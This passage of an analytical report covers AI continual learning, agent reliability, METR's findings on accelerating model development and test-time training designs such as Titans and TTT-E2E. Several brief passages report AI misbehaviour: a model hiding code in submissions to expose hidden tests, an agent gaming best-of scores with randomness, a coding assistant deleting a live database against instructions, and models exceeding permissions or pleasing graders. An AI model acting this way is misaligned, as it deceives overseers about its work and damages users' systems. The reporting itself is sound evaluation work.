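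So Sutskever's complaint that models generalise much worse than people doesn't hold everywhere. In small games with fixed rules, a model can now learn from less experience than most people need. But ARC Prize itself says these games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and it doesn't regard Astra as human-level AI.

In a third harness, where it could run code, Astra wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a route finder, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. Once a rule is in a program, a frozen model can run it instead of working it out again from its context.

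### A curve for twelve hours of work

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, follows agents for much longer. It gave five models 134 tasks, including scientific analysis, software, mathematical proofs and games, with at least 12 hours for each. An agent can test its work freely in its own workspace, and can also submit it to a separate judge, which runs hidden tests and returns a score or other feedback. The tasks for which human experts recorded their effort took them 57 hours on average.

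The score at any moment is the best that the agent has achieved so far. Progress on a single task is uneven, with long plateaus and sudden jumps, but the average over all 134 tasks closely follows a curve called a log-sigmoid:

S(t) = Sₘₐₓ ÷ (1 + (tₘᵢₔ ÷ t)^β).

Here t is the time spent, Sₘₐₓ is the level the curve approaches, tₘᵢₔ is the time at which it reaches half that level, and β sets how steep the curve is. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of time.

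Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points after two hours, 45.7 after four and 49.8 after eight. The log-sigmoid that passes through these three scores has Sₘₐₓ = 54.3, tₘᵢₔ = 0.83 hours and β = 1.06. For 12 hours it gives

(0.83 ÷ 12)^1.06 ≈ 0.059, so S(12) ≈ 54.3 ÷ 1.059 ≈ 51.3.

The measured score was also 51.3. On this curve, another 12 hours would add only about 1.5 points, so Opus 4.8 achieves most of its possible gain on a task in the first few hours. Zhu and colleagues ran a similar check on all five models. They fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours and predicted the rest with a typical error of less than one point.

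They explain the shape by supposing that each solved part of a task makes related parts easier. If x is the share of the attainable score that an agent has achieved, then

rate of progress in log time = β × x × (1 − x).

Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on. Once it has a program that runs, for example, it can find the next bug. Progress slows again near the end because little is left to do.

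The data don't confirm this theory as strongly as the close fit suggests. A best-so-far score can never fall, and averaging hundreds of runs evens out the jumps, so a smooth rising curve was almost guaranteed. Three other S-shaped curves fit nearly as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points against 0.39 for the log-sigmoid. The curve is useful for forecasting, but it doesn't show what the agent is doing when its score goes up.

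### Learning, or just more attempts?

Zhu and colleagues also report that agents' learning speed doubles roughly every three months. They selected 18 tasks on which different models' first attempts scored about the same, 6.9 points on average, and measured how much each model improved in two hours. The improvement grew about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025, and GPT-5.5, released 221 days later in April 2026, which would mean it doubled about every 74 days. The slower three-month figure comes from a line through the two best models at each release date.

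Matching the first attempts is a sensible way to avoid crediting a model for knowledge it already had. It doesn't fully solve the problem, since a newer model may know things that become useful only in the second hour. The trend also can't continue forever, because the maximum score is 100.

A bigger difficulty is that best-so-far scores rise with repeated attempts even when the agent learns nothing. Suppose each attempt gets a random score between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. The expected best of n attempts is 100 × n ÷ (n + 1), which is 50 for one attempt and about 86 for six. A similar problem arose while Zhu and colleagues were building the benchmark. An agent writing a program to play the game NetHack found that more randomness would improve its chance of one very good result. Over 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its average was 484. Zhu and colleagues revised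 or removed the tasks on which they found such tricks.

To test whether the agent was learning or just benefiting from several chances to get lucky, researchers gave Opus 4.8 a total of 12 hours on each of 17 tasks under two conditions. In one, the agent worked continuously and kept its files and feedback. In the other, it made six separate two-hour attempts, starting from scratch each time, and only the best result counted. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the restarts 36.1, so repeated attempts alone don't explain the improvement.

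The difference of 6.9 points still reflects more than learning, because the agent that worked continuously also kept its half-finished work. Someone who spends 12 hours writing a program will usually get further than someone who has to delete it every two hours, even if neither becomes a better programmer. A stricter test would give the restarted agent either the files without the history of what had failed, or the notes without the files.

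Zhu and colleagues also didn't repeat the restart experiment across generations of models. The experiment shows that one model gained from experience, and the three-month trend shows that newer models improve faster, but neither shows that the benefit of experience is doubling. There is indirect evidence that it may be growing, because newer models turned a larger share of their submissions into new best scores, so their faster improvement didn't come only from submitting more often. That could mean that they learn more from feedback, or that they have better ideas to begin with.

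One long run shows that at least some of the progress comes from feedback. GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves, and its score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 over 12 hours. Only 27 of its 224 submissions meaningfully improved the result. When general changes to the signal processing stopped helping, the judge's separate scores for each part of the task showed that GPT-5.5's model of the colliding objects was the weakest part. GPT-5.5 then concentrated on that part and raised that part's score from 64 to 89 in about an hour.

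### What deserves the credit?

Even where newer models clearly gain more from practice, it is hard to say why. Anthropic may have changed the model's size, training data, reinforcement learning, design or all of these between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5. The leading companies don't publish these details. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has only about one page on the model's data and training.

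The closest outside look at the causes comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and published the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast as before on an index that combines many benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

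This finding is consistent with scale still contributing to progress. Suppose a company's computing power grows fourfold every year, and its models gain 10 points each year until one year they gain 19. More compute could still account for 10 of those points, but something else has to account for the other 9. METR's result concerns only the extra gain. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had raised the possibility that an unusually large and unsustainable jump in training compute lay behind a strong result on agent tasks. METR's result counts against that explanation of recent progress.

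Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Researchers with AI assistants could have found better training data, better reinforcement learning or a better architecture, and the guess doesn't distinguish between these. Anthropic had METR's most informative evidence on this question redacted. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said revealing the causes would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

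The speed-up is somewhat uncertain. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the method of analysis, and is 1.4 times when the analysis includes other developers' models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the acceleration becomes clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) points out that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. The index also doesn't measure learning gains, so a model could rise on it without getting better at learning from practice.

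Post-training is the explanation with the strongest circumstantial evidence. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration in the best score on a similar index to April 2024, roughly when companies began to develop reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that reasoning models brought a one-off jump and have since improved two to three times as fast as other models. But companies may have changed other things in the same period.

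Reinforcement learning on long tasks rewards useful notes, so it is also a plausible explanation for the better notes in EBR-bench. Epoch AI suggested in July that training focused on similar games could probably raise scores too. If the models were trained that way, they may have become better at learning games without becoming much better at learning an office job.

The network's design may have changed. Better attention over long texts, for instance, could help a model use its notes, and nobody outside the company would be able to tell. That would improve how the model reads without giving it a new place to store what it learns. The EBR-bench gains don't require such a place, since notes and summaries carried the lessons from game to game.

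The companies could separate these causes more directly. Anthropic could run EBR-bench on one pretrained network before and after reinforcement learning, then on a larger network with the same post-training, and compare the learning gains. Epoch AI can't do this because it can test only the finished models.

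## Does more capability bring more reliable behaviour?

A model that solves a task once may fail it on the next attempt. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success each time it tries a task. It will succeed at least once in five attempts 99% of the time (1 − 0.4⁵), but in all five only 8% of the time (0.6⁵). The first figure matters to a mathematician who can check five proofs and keep one that works, while the second matters to an airline that lets the agent issue refunds unattended. Newer models have clearly improved on the first figure, but the evidence on the second is mixed.

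### A hundred steps at 99%

Long tasks make small error rates expensive. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the task, its chance of completing 100 independent steps is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

To complete 99% of such tasks, it could make only about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

However, real errors aren't independent. An agent that misunderstands one project may fail at it every time and do well on the next. The small web agent described at the start of this report completed 60% of one-step tasks. If its errors were independent, it would have completed 22% of three-step tasks, 8% of five-step tasks and 0.6% of ten-step tasks. It actually completed 40%, 20% and 6.7%, so its failures probably clustered in certain tasks.

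Agents can also notice and repair mistakes. If the agent with the 99% success rate caught and fixed nine out of ten of its errors, only one step in 1,000 would stay wrong, and it would complete 90% of the 100-step tasks. But an uncaught mistake can make later steps worse, because it stays in the context and the agent builds on it.

### Four kinds of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) assesses reliability separately from average performance, as aviation and nuclear engineering do. The researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The most recent included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models were tested on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing and work with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used the 26 tasks that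 earlier checks had found free of errors. Each model attempted every task five times.

| Dimension | How they tested it | What changed in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeated the same task | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Broke tools, changed data formats and reworded requests | Most models coped well with faults and formats; modest gains on rewording |
| Predictability | Compared the agent's stated confidence with its results | Confidence matched average success better, but on GAIA was no better at separating successes from failures |
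| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules | Far fewer violations; wrong charges and refunds were still the most common |

The overall score averages the first three dimensions. Safety is reported separately so that averaging can't hide a rare disaster. Over 24 months of releases, the overall score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more.

The result for consistency needs some care. For each task, the score for consistent outcomes is

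(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always solves six tasks out of ten and never solves the other four scores a perfect 1. An agent that solves every task in three attempts out of five has the same 60% accuracy but scores 0.04. The first is easier to use, because its owner can learn which tasks to keep away from it. But a model that goes from never solving a hard task to solving it three times in five also drops from 1 to 0.04 on that task, although it has become more useful. Some of the apparent lack of progress may therefore come from models that now sometimes solve tasks they used to fail every time.

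Rabanser and colleagues also found that larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. They suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between attempts. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Some variation remained even when the researchers set models to always choose the most probable token. Tiny rounding differences, which depend partly on how busy the server is, can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model chooses, and the rest of the attempt then differs.

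Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model capable enough to always be right would also be consistent, but they argue that current agents are far from perfect accuracy and that two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. Their argument is sound for the models they tested. However, their conclusion is broader than their evidence, which comes from two benchmarks with one harness each, and harnesses have made a large difference in other tests.

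Accuracy and consistency both need reporting, as a more recent result shows. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a test on spreadsheets and financial reports correctly on all five attempts. A model with 62.5% accuracy would get this score if it always answered the same questions correctly and always failed the others. A model with a 91% chance of answering each question correctly on any attempt would get the same score. The first model would need new abilities to improve, while the second would need to use its existing abilities more consistently.

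### Task lengths at 50% and 80%

METR, the evaluator that studied Anthropic's progress, measures how long a task can be before a model becomes likely to fail. It times skilled people on software tasks, then fits a curve relating each model's success rate to those times. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts 80%. Both are measured in human working time, and the model itself usually takes much less.

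The curve has roughly the form

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β),

where t is the human working time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets the steepness. With a β of 1, chosen for easy arithmetic, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of 3 hours and a 99% horizon of about 7 minutes. If the 50% horizon then rose to 48 hours, the 80% horizon would rise to 12 hours, and success on a three-hour task would rise from 80% to 94%.

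METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports very similar trends in the length of tasks that models can complete at 50% and 80% success rates. So a more capable model is more reliable at tasks of a given length, but it still often fails the longest tasks it can manage. This is compatible with slow progress on consistency, particularly if people give each new model harder work.

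*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of the 50% time horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. For the earlier Opus 4.5, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists 4.9 hours, with an interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. By May 2026, METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

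METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Even the 80% horizon doesn't strictly measure whether a model does the same thing every time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and varied on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success in each attempt at every task, it would pass all six of METR's usual attempts on fewer than 2% of the tasks.

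A model that finds an unauthorised route to a high score is capable in one sense, but people can't rely on it to do the task. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted such attempts.

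METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models kept improving on tasks that a computer can check but were weaker at judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

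In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that METR's chart is also too optimistic a forecast for everyday work. He cites OpenAI's internal data, which are evidence against extrapolations of the chart. The 80% horizon on real work still grew between June and October 2026, but far more slowly than those extrapolations had implied.

### Models that know the rule and break it

Some unreliable behaviour comes from a gap between knowing and doing, in which a model works out the right action and then takes another. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap in Google's Gemma2 models, which are small and old by current standards. Each model had 50 presses to earn as much as possible from a row of buttons with unknown average payouts. A good player tries enough buttons to find the best one before settling on it.

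A standard rule for this problem, upper confidence bound (UCB), scores each button by its average payout so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the player presses that button more often. Untried buttons come first because their payouts are unknown. The researchers asked the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, to write out the rule, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button 87% of the time. When it did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the most promising of the buttons it had already tried.

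The largest model was less likely to repeat a bad choice, but it still explored too little. The 2-billion-parameter model tended to choose whichever button appeared most often in its history, even if that button gave a low reward. After many repetitions it did so 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the largest model. With ten buttons to choose from, the largest model tried only about 65% of them, the same as the 9-billion-parameter model.

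Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for the payouts they earned after reasoning in words. Both came closer to the best possible total. The share of buttons the smallest model tried rose by 12 percentage points, though it still explored too little. An extra reward for pressing an untried button raised that share from about 50% to 70%. Fine-tuning the model on examples of the UCB rule's choices brought its results close to UCB's.

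These results suggest that the models' design allowed them to explore, but their training hadn't taught them to. They don't show exactly how much of the gap reinforcement learning closed, because the 87% and 21% come from the largest model, which the researchers didn't retrain.

Later models have sometimes failed in a similar way outside games. Rabanser and colleagues cite an incident in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. This is close to the Monday example, except that the rule was already in place.

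Results from OpenAI's newer models are some evidence that this kind of failure can quickly become less common. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it has permission to do. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. OpenAI changed pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment methods together, so we can't tell from the test which of them helped. The test also covers only one kind of overstepping, so a model could pass it and still ignore other rules.

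Such improvements may not last, either. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, a weakness he thought newer models had overcome. He also finds it very good at producing what an AI grader will like. His evidence is mostly users' impressions, but the complaint fits a known problem with reinforcement learning, which improves whatever the reward measures.

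### Six models at Epoch AI's own work

In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on Epoch AI's general capability index. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. So even a top benchmark score doesn't guarantee work that an employer would accept.

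AI's remaining weaknesses are getting harder to describe. According to One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, AI still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but no longer because of simple errors or made-up facts.

Models can fall short of an employer's standard and still be improving fast. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of freelance projects, in fields such as architecture and animation, that an AI system completes at least as well as a paid professional. The best system scored 2.5% when the index came out, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Better harnesses account for some of the rise, but more capability evidently also brings more acceptable work.

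### Undertrained, or never told?

One way to sort these failures is by whether the agent had the lesson available when it failed. Gemma2 had just written down the right button, so better memory wouldn't have helped it. Nor would it help an agent that handles a request correctly and then fails when a customer words it differently. Both failures look like undertrained behaviour, which a developer can train against by rewarding the right action across many wordings and repeated attempts. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers already train for calibration and safety, which would explain why those improved while consistency hardly did. Consistency may also be harder to train.

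Judgment may be undertrained too, but it is harder to reward because no program can check whether a research question was worth asking. Better post-training could still help if developers find good enough graders. Models may not be good enough at grading yet. Newsroom America reports that in METR's update, they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Other failures happen because the lesson is no longer in the agent's context. In a long coding session, compaction can remove the reason an earlier fix didn't work, so the agent may try it again. Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes an experimental feature in Codex that keeps notes across context windows and recovers failed attempts and test results from earlier messages. The feature changes the harness but not the model's weights.

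Epoch AI's result could reflect both kinds of failure. Training might supply some of what the models lacked, but an employee also learns from months of comments which findings colleagues consider important. METR deliberately leaves most of that knowledge out of its tasks and compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project. A model could do very well on METR's tasks and still repeat a mistake that an editor had corrected several times. Training on many users' work, as with Cursor's updates, wouldn't teach it what one editor prefers.

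## What changes when a network updates its own weights as it reads?

If a network had a built-in rule for changing some of its weights as it reads, an editor's preferences could reach those weights during the editor's own session. Researchers call these fast weights, and the ones set by ordinary training slow weights. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) dates the idea to the 1980s. Since 2024, several groups have built it into language models, mostly to help them read long texts with less computation.

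### A memory made of one number

Suppose a memory consists of a single number, w, which starts at 0. Given a key k, it returns w × k. To store a value v for that key, the network takes one step of gradient descent on the error ½(wk − v)²:

new w = w − β × (wk − v) × k,

where β is the step size. Let the key be 1, the value 10 and β 0.5. The memory returns 0 at first, so the step moves w to 5. If the same pair comes up twice more, w rises to 7.5 and then 8.75.

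Now the text gives a conflicting pair, with the same key and the value 2. Three steps take w to 5.38, 3.69 and 2.84. The memory now returns nearly the new value and has no record that the answer used to be 10. This is useful if the fact has changed, but if both facts should survive, it is a very small example of catastrophic forgetting.

A memory made of more numbers can store more pairs. A memory holding (10, 2) returns 10 for the key (1, 0) and 2 for the key (0, 1), and because these keys don't overlap, storing a value for one doesn't change the value for the other. If the network then stores the value 4 for the key (0.6, 0.8), with β at 1, the keys do overlap. The memory returns 7.6 for the new key before the update, which changes its contents to (7.84, −0.88). It now correctly returns 4 for the new key, but it returns 7.84 and −0.88 for the old keys instead of 10 and 2. With keys of length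 128, such a memory can hold at most 128 pairs without interference.

This method is called the delta rule because it writes the difference between the right value and the one the memory returned. Linear attention, an older and simpler method, adds every new value regardless of what is already stored. With β at 1, a key given the value 10 and then 2 would return 12 under linear attention. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) derives both rules as gradient steps on different measures of error. In the earlier example of in-context learning, linear attention would compute and store the rule (2, 3), so it could discard the examples.

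### Test-time training layers

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, turned this into a general recipe, in which the memory can be any small network f with weights W. Their test-time training (TTT) layer replaces attention and does three things with each token:

1. It multiplies the token by learned grids of slow weights to get a key, a value and a query.
2. It takes a gradient step on ‖f(key; W) − value‖², which changes W.
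3. It outputs f(query; W).

Ordinary training sets the starting value of W and the grids that produce keys and values, so that the updates made during reading help to predict the next token. Only those updates fit W to a particular text. The memory has a fixed size, so each token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is, whereas attention takes more computation with each new token.

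Sun and colleagues tested two versions of TTT, one with a linear memory and one with a two-layer network, in models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, trained on roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They compared them with a transformer and with Mamba, a recurrent network that, like TTT, compresses the text into a state of fixed size. They measured perplexity, which is 10 if the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. On books, both TTT versions kept predicting better throughout a 32,000-token context, while Mamba stopped improving after 16,000. With 2,000 tokens there was little difference. The transformer still had good perplexity at 8,000 tokens but used more computation.

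How often the memory updates matters a great deal. In a 125-million-parameter model, moving step by step from linear attention to the full TTT design cut perplexity from 15.23 to 11.09. The largest gain, 1.70, came from recomputing the error after every 16 tokens instead of measuring all errors against the starting weights. Errors measured against the starting weights don't reflect what the memory has stored since, so the updates can't correct it.

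### Surprise, momentum and forgetting in Titans

Google's Titans design keeps attention for nearby text and adds a fast-weight memory for the distant past. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, define its update with two equations:

Sₜ = ηₜ × Sₜ₋₁ − θₜ × (gradient of the error on token t)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ) × Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

M stands for the memory's weights. The gradient is the "momentary surprise", which is large when the memory returns the wrong value. S carries some of that surprise over to later tokens, because what follows a surprising event is often worth storing too. α is the share of the old memory to erase. The network recomputes η, θ and α for each token, so it can learn to clear the memory when the subject changes.

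In the one-number memory, let η and θ both be 0.5 and α be 0.1, with the same error as before. Storing the value 10 for the key 1 gives S = 5 and M = 5. If the next token has the key 0, its gradient is zero, so S falls to 2.5 and M becomes 0.9 × 5 + 2.5 = 7. Forgetting removes 0.5 from M, but the 2.5 from S still moves it closer to 10, even though the second token contained nothing to store.

The variant that did best on long texts splits the text into segments. It uses each segment to look up related material in the memory, puts the result in front of the segment, and runs attention over both. It then uses the output to update the memory.

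Behrouz and colleagues trained models with 170 million to 760 million parameters on 15 to 30 billion tokens. At the largest size, this variant had a perplexity of 19.9 on Wikipedia text, compared with 25.2 for a transformer and 19.9 for the best rival hybrid of attention and a recurrent network. It averaged 52.5% on reasoning and knowledge tests, compared with 48.6% for the transformer and 51.4% for the hybrid. On "needle in a haystack" tests, which hide one item in a long irrelevant text, it found 95% to 98% of items at 16,000 tokens, while Mamba 2 found at most 5%. That comparison doesn't include a transformer with full attention, the strongest competitor on this kind of test.

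Titans also beat GPT-4 on BABILong, a test of reasoning over facts scattered through very long documents. But the researchers had fine-tuned Titans for the test, so the result doesn't show that a small model with a memory is generally better than GPT-4.

The independent evidence is mixed. Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, rebuilt the design from its description because Google had not released the code. On film recommendations, adding the memory raised their version's score from 0.34 to 0.43, where a higher score means the right film was ranked nearer the top, but an established method scored 0.45. They think the main problem was that the input was cut into pieces of 32 to 128 tokens, and the memory only partly made up for this.

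### Training a transformer's own layers

Tandon and colleagues wanted to change the transformer less. In their method, TTT-E2E (for "end-to-end"), attention covers only the latest 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens the model takes a training step on the text it has just read, using the same next-token prediction error as in pretraining:

new W = W − η × average gradient over those 1,000 tokens.

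The weights that update as the network reads, W, are the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network's blocks. Each of these blocks also has a second feed-forward layer that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

Dynamic evaluation is an old technique that keeps training an ordinary model on the text while the model reads it. In a small test without attention, it barely improved prediction, because pretraining had optimised the starting weights for a model that would not be updated further. TTT-E2E therefore runs the updates during pretraining too, and adjusts the starting weights to minimise the error after those updates. In the same small test, this did almost as well as full attention.

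The main experiments used a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 164 billion tokens. They compared TTT-E2E with six baselines: full attention, sliding-window attention, a mixture of the two, Mamba 2, Gated DeltaNet (a delta-rule memory with forgetting) and an earlier TTT design. TTT-E2E predicted the text of books better than full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens, and its lead stayed the same as the text grew longer. At 128,000 tokens, it processed a prompt 2.7 times as fast as full attention.

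Most of the lead came from early tokens, and it was already there before the first update, so it isn't purely a result of better memory. Tandon and colleagues suggest that full attention has to use one set of weights for every possible continuation, while TTT-E2E's starting weights only have to suit the text just ahead.

On needle tests full attention won by a huge margin. These are the results at 128,000 tokens:

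| Hidden item | Full attention | TTT-E2E | Sliding window without updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass key | 99% | 6% | 7% |
| Number | 86% | 5% | 5% |
| Long random code | 64% | 3% | 5% |

An 8,000-token window covers about 6% of a 128,000-token text. So TTT-E2E found items about as often as they would fall inside the window by chance, and the weight updates evidently didn't help. In a 64,000-token text, the window covers 12.5%, and TTT-E2E found 13% of pass keys. Tandon and colleagues accept this as a consequence of compression, which drops details that seem irrelevant.

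Monday's correction about the test database is one line in a long session, so it might disappear in the same way. The correction should be more likely to be retained than a random code because it is more useful for predicting later text, but nobody has tested TTT-E2E on corrections.

Training is also slow. With 8,000-token texts, the usual length for pretraining, it took 3.4 times as long as training a transformer with full attention.

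### Updating an existing model in place

Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, apply fast weights to models that already exist. A modern feed-forward layer has three grids of weights. In-place TTT freezes two and updates the third, which produces the layer's output, after each chunk of 512 to 1,024 tokens:

new W = W + η × V̂ᵀZ.

Z contains the keys, which are the signals that reach the third grid. V̂ contains the values to store. A small trained component builds these values from the tokens that follow each position in the chunk, so the memory learns what tends to come next instead of copying the current token. Like linear attention, the rule only adds to what is stored. The hardware can therefore compute the updates for many chunks at once, but a corrected value doesn't erase the old one.

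The researchers gave Qwen3-4B about 35 billion tokens of further training, with and without the updates, then used a similar procedure on two larger models. The scores below are percentages on RULER, a set of tests of finding and using information in long texts:

| Model | Text length in tokens | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4,000 | 96.6 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64,000 | 74.3 | 78.7 |
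| Qwen3-4B | 128,000 | 74.8 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 256,000 | 41.7 | 43.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64,000 | 81.6 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64,000 | 67.9 | 70.6 |

These models kept full attention, so the updates supplemented it. In another experiment, which shows how far updates can replace full attention, Feng and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter models from scratch on 120 billion tokens. At 8,000 tokens, a model with sliding-window attention scored 9.9% without updates and 26.8% with them, while a model with full attention and no updates scored 38.1%. The updates therefore closed about 60% of the gap between sliding-window and full attention.

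### Is this a new architecture?

Tandon and colleagues describe TTT-E2E as continual learning "rather than architecture design". As evidence, they switched off the updates in a 760-million-parameter version and found that the remaining changes to the transformer made almost no difference to its prediction error (2.825 against 2.827). *Select-TTT* (2026), a follow-up to in-place TTT, also describes the earlier method as needing no changes to the architecture.

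The experiment with updates switched off shows that the benefit comes from the update rule, not the rearranged layers. Because that rule is built into the network, all of these designs still count as architectural changes under the earlier definition, although in-place TTT hardly changes which components the network has.

For developers, it matters more whether they can add fast weights to a model they already have. In-place TTT shows that they can, with some further training. Tandon and colleagues think TTT-E2E could also start from an ordinary pretrained transformer, which would avoid most of its slow training, but they left this for later work. If such conversions work well, a company can keep scaling transformers and add fast weights afterwards.

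### What has reached released models

The simplest kind of fast weights is already in some of the largest open models. In July 2026, Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which Kimi (2026) calls the first open model of that size. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka counts 93 layers, of which 69 use a delta-rule memory with a separate forgetting rate for each channel and the other 24 use attention. K3.1 Pro, released in November, keeps the 69 memory layers and makes the attention in the rest more selective. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 is divided similarly, with full attention in a quarter of its layers. Each of its delta-rule memories is a 128-by-128 grid of numbers, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026).

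Fast weights therefore work at scale, but as a more efficient substitute for only part of attention. Developers have kept some attention layers, which suggests that they still need exact recall. This fits the needle-in-a-haystack results.

Published tests of richer memories are much smaller. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on about 15 billion tokens. *Universal Test-Time Training* (October 2026) used up to 760 million parameters and 43 billion tokens. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that Google's Jeff Dean said future Gemini models could incorporate Titans. Google doesn't publish Gemini's full design, so outsiders can't tell whether any Gemini model uses it.

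### Remembering a text and learning from experience

Before each new input, most of these methods erase what they have learned, which is why in-place TTT could not build up skills in the comparison of eight methods. Kimi K3's memory likewise lasts for only a single request. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) uses the term "test-time memory" for fast weights that depend on the current text, and distinguishes them from the pretrained weights, which stay fixed.

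If the coding agent had such a memory on Monday, the correction would change its fast weights and might affect the rest of the session. But the software would reset those weights when the session ended, so the agent's consolidation rate would be zero.

Simply not resetting the weights might work in some settings. Tandon and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot's controller trained itself on its own video stream and improved much more without resets. But a robot in one workplace sees much the same scene for hours, while a coding agent may switch projects several times a day.

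Di Nepi and colleagues tried something closer to lasting learning from text. They trained their version of Titans on 30% of a collection of news articles, then froze everything except the memory, which kept learning. After 50 rounds, the model's accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and further rounds slowly made it worse. They suggest that the frozen layers kept producing keys and values that no longer suited the changing memory. Their model was tiny and initially got only about 5% of missing words right, so the result is weak evidence about large models.

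The training objective may be a more general obstacle. These networks learn to make updates that help predict the rest of the same text. Training doesn't reward an update for being useful a week later, after hundreds of unrelated updates. The results with dynamic evaluation suggest that the objective matters, since updates worked poorly when training had not prepared the model for them. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* partly addresses this by adding questions during post-training that the model must answer from its memory. A developer could extend this to questions about earlier sessions. Hope, a later design from the Titans group, instead updates different layers at different speeds.

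### The cost of keeping the changes

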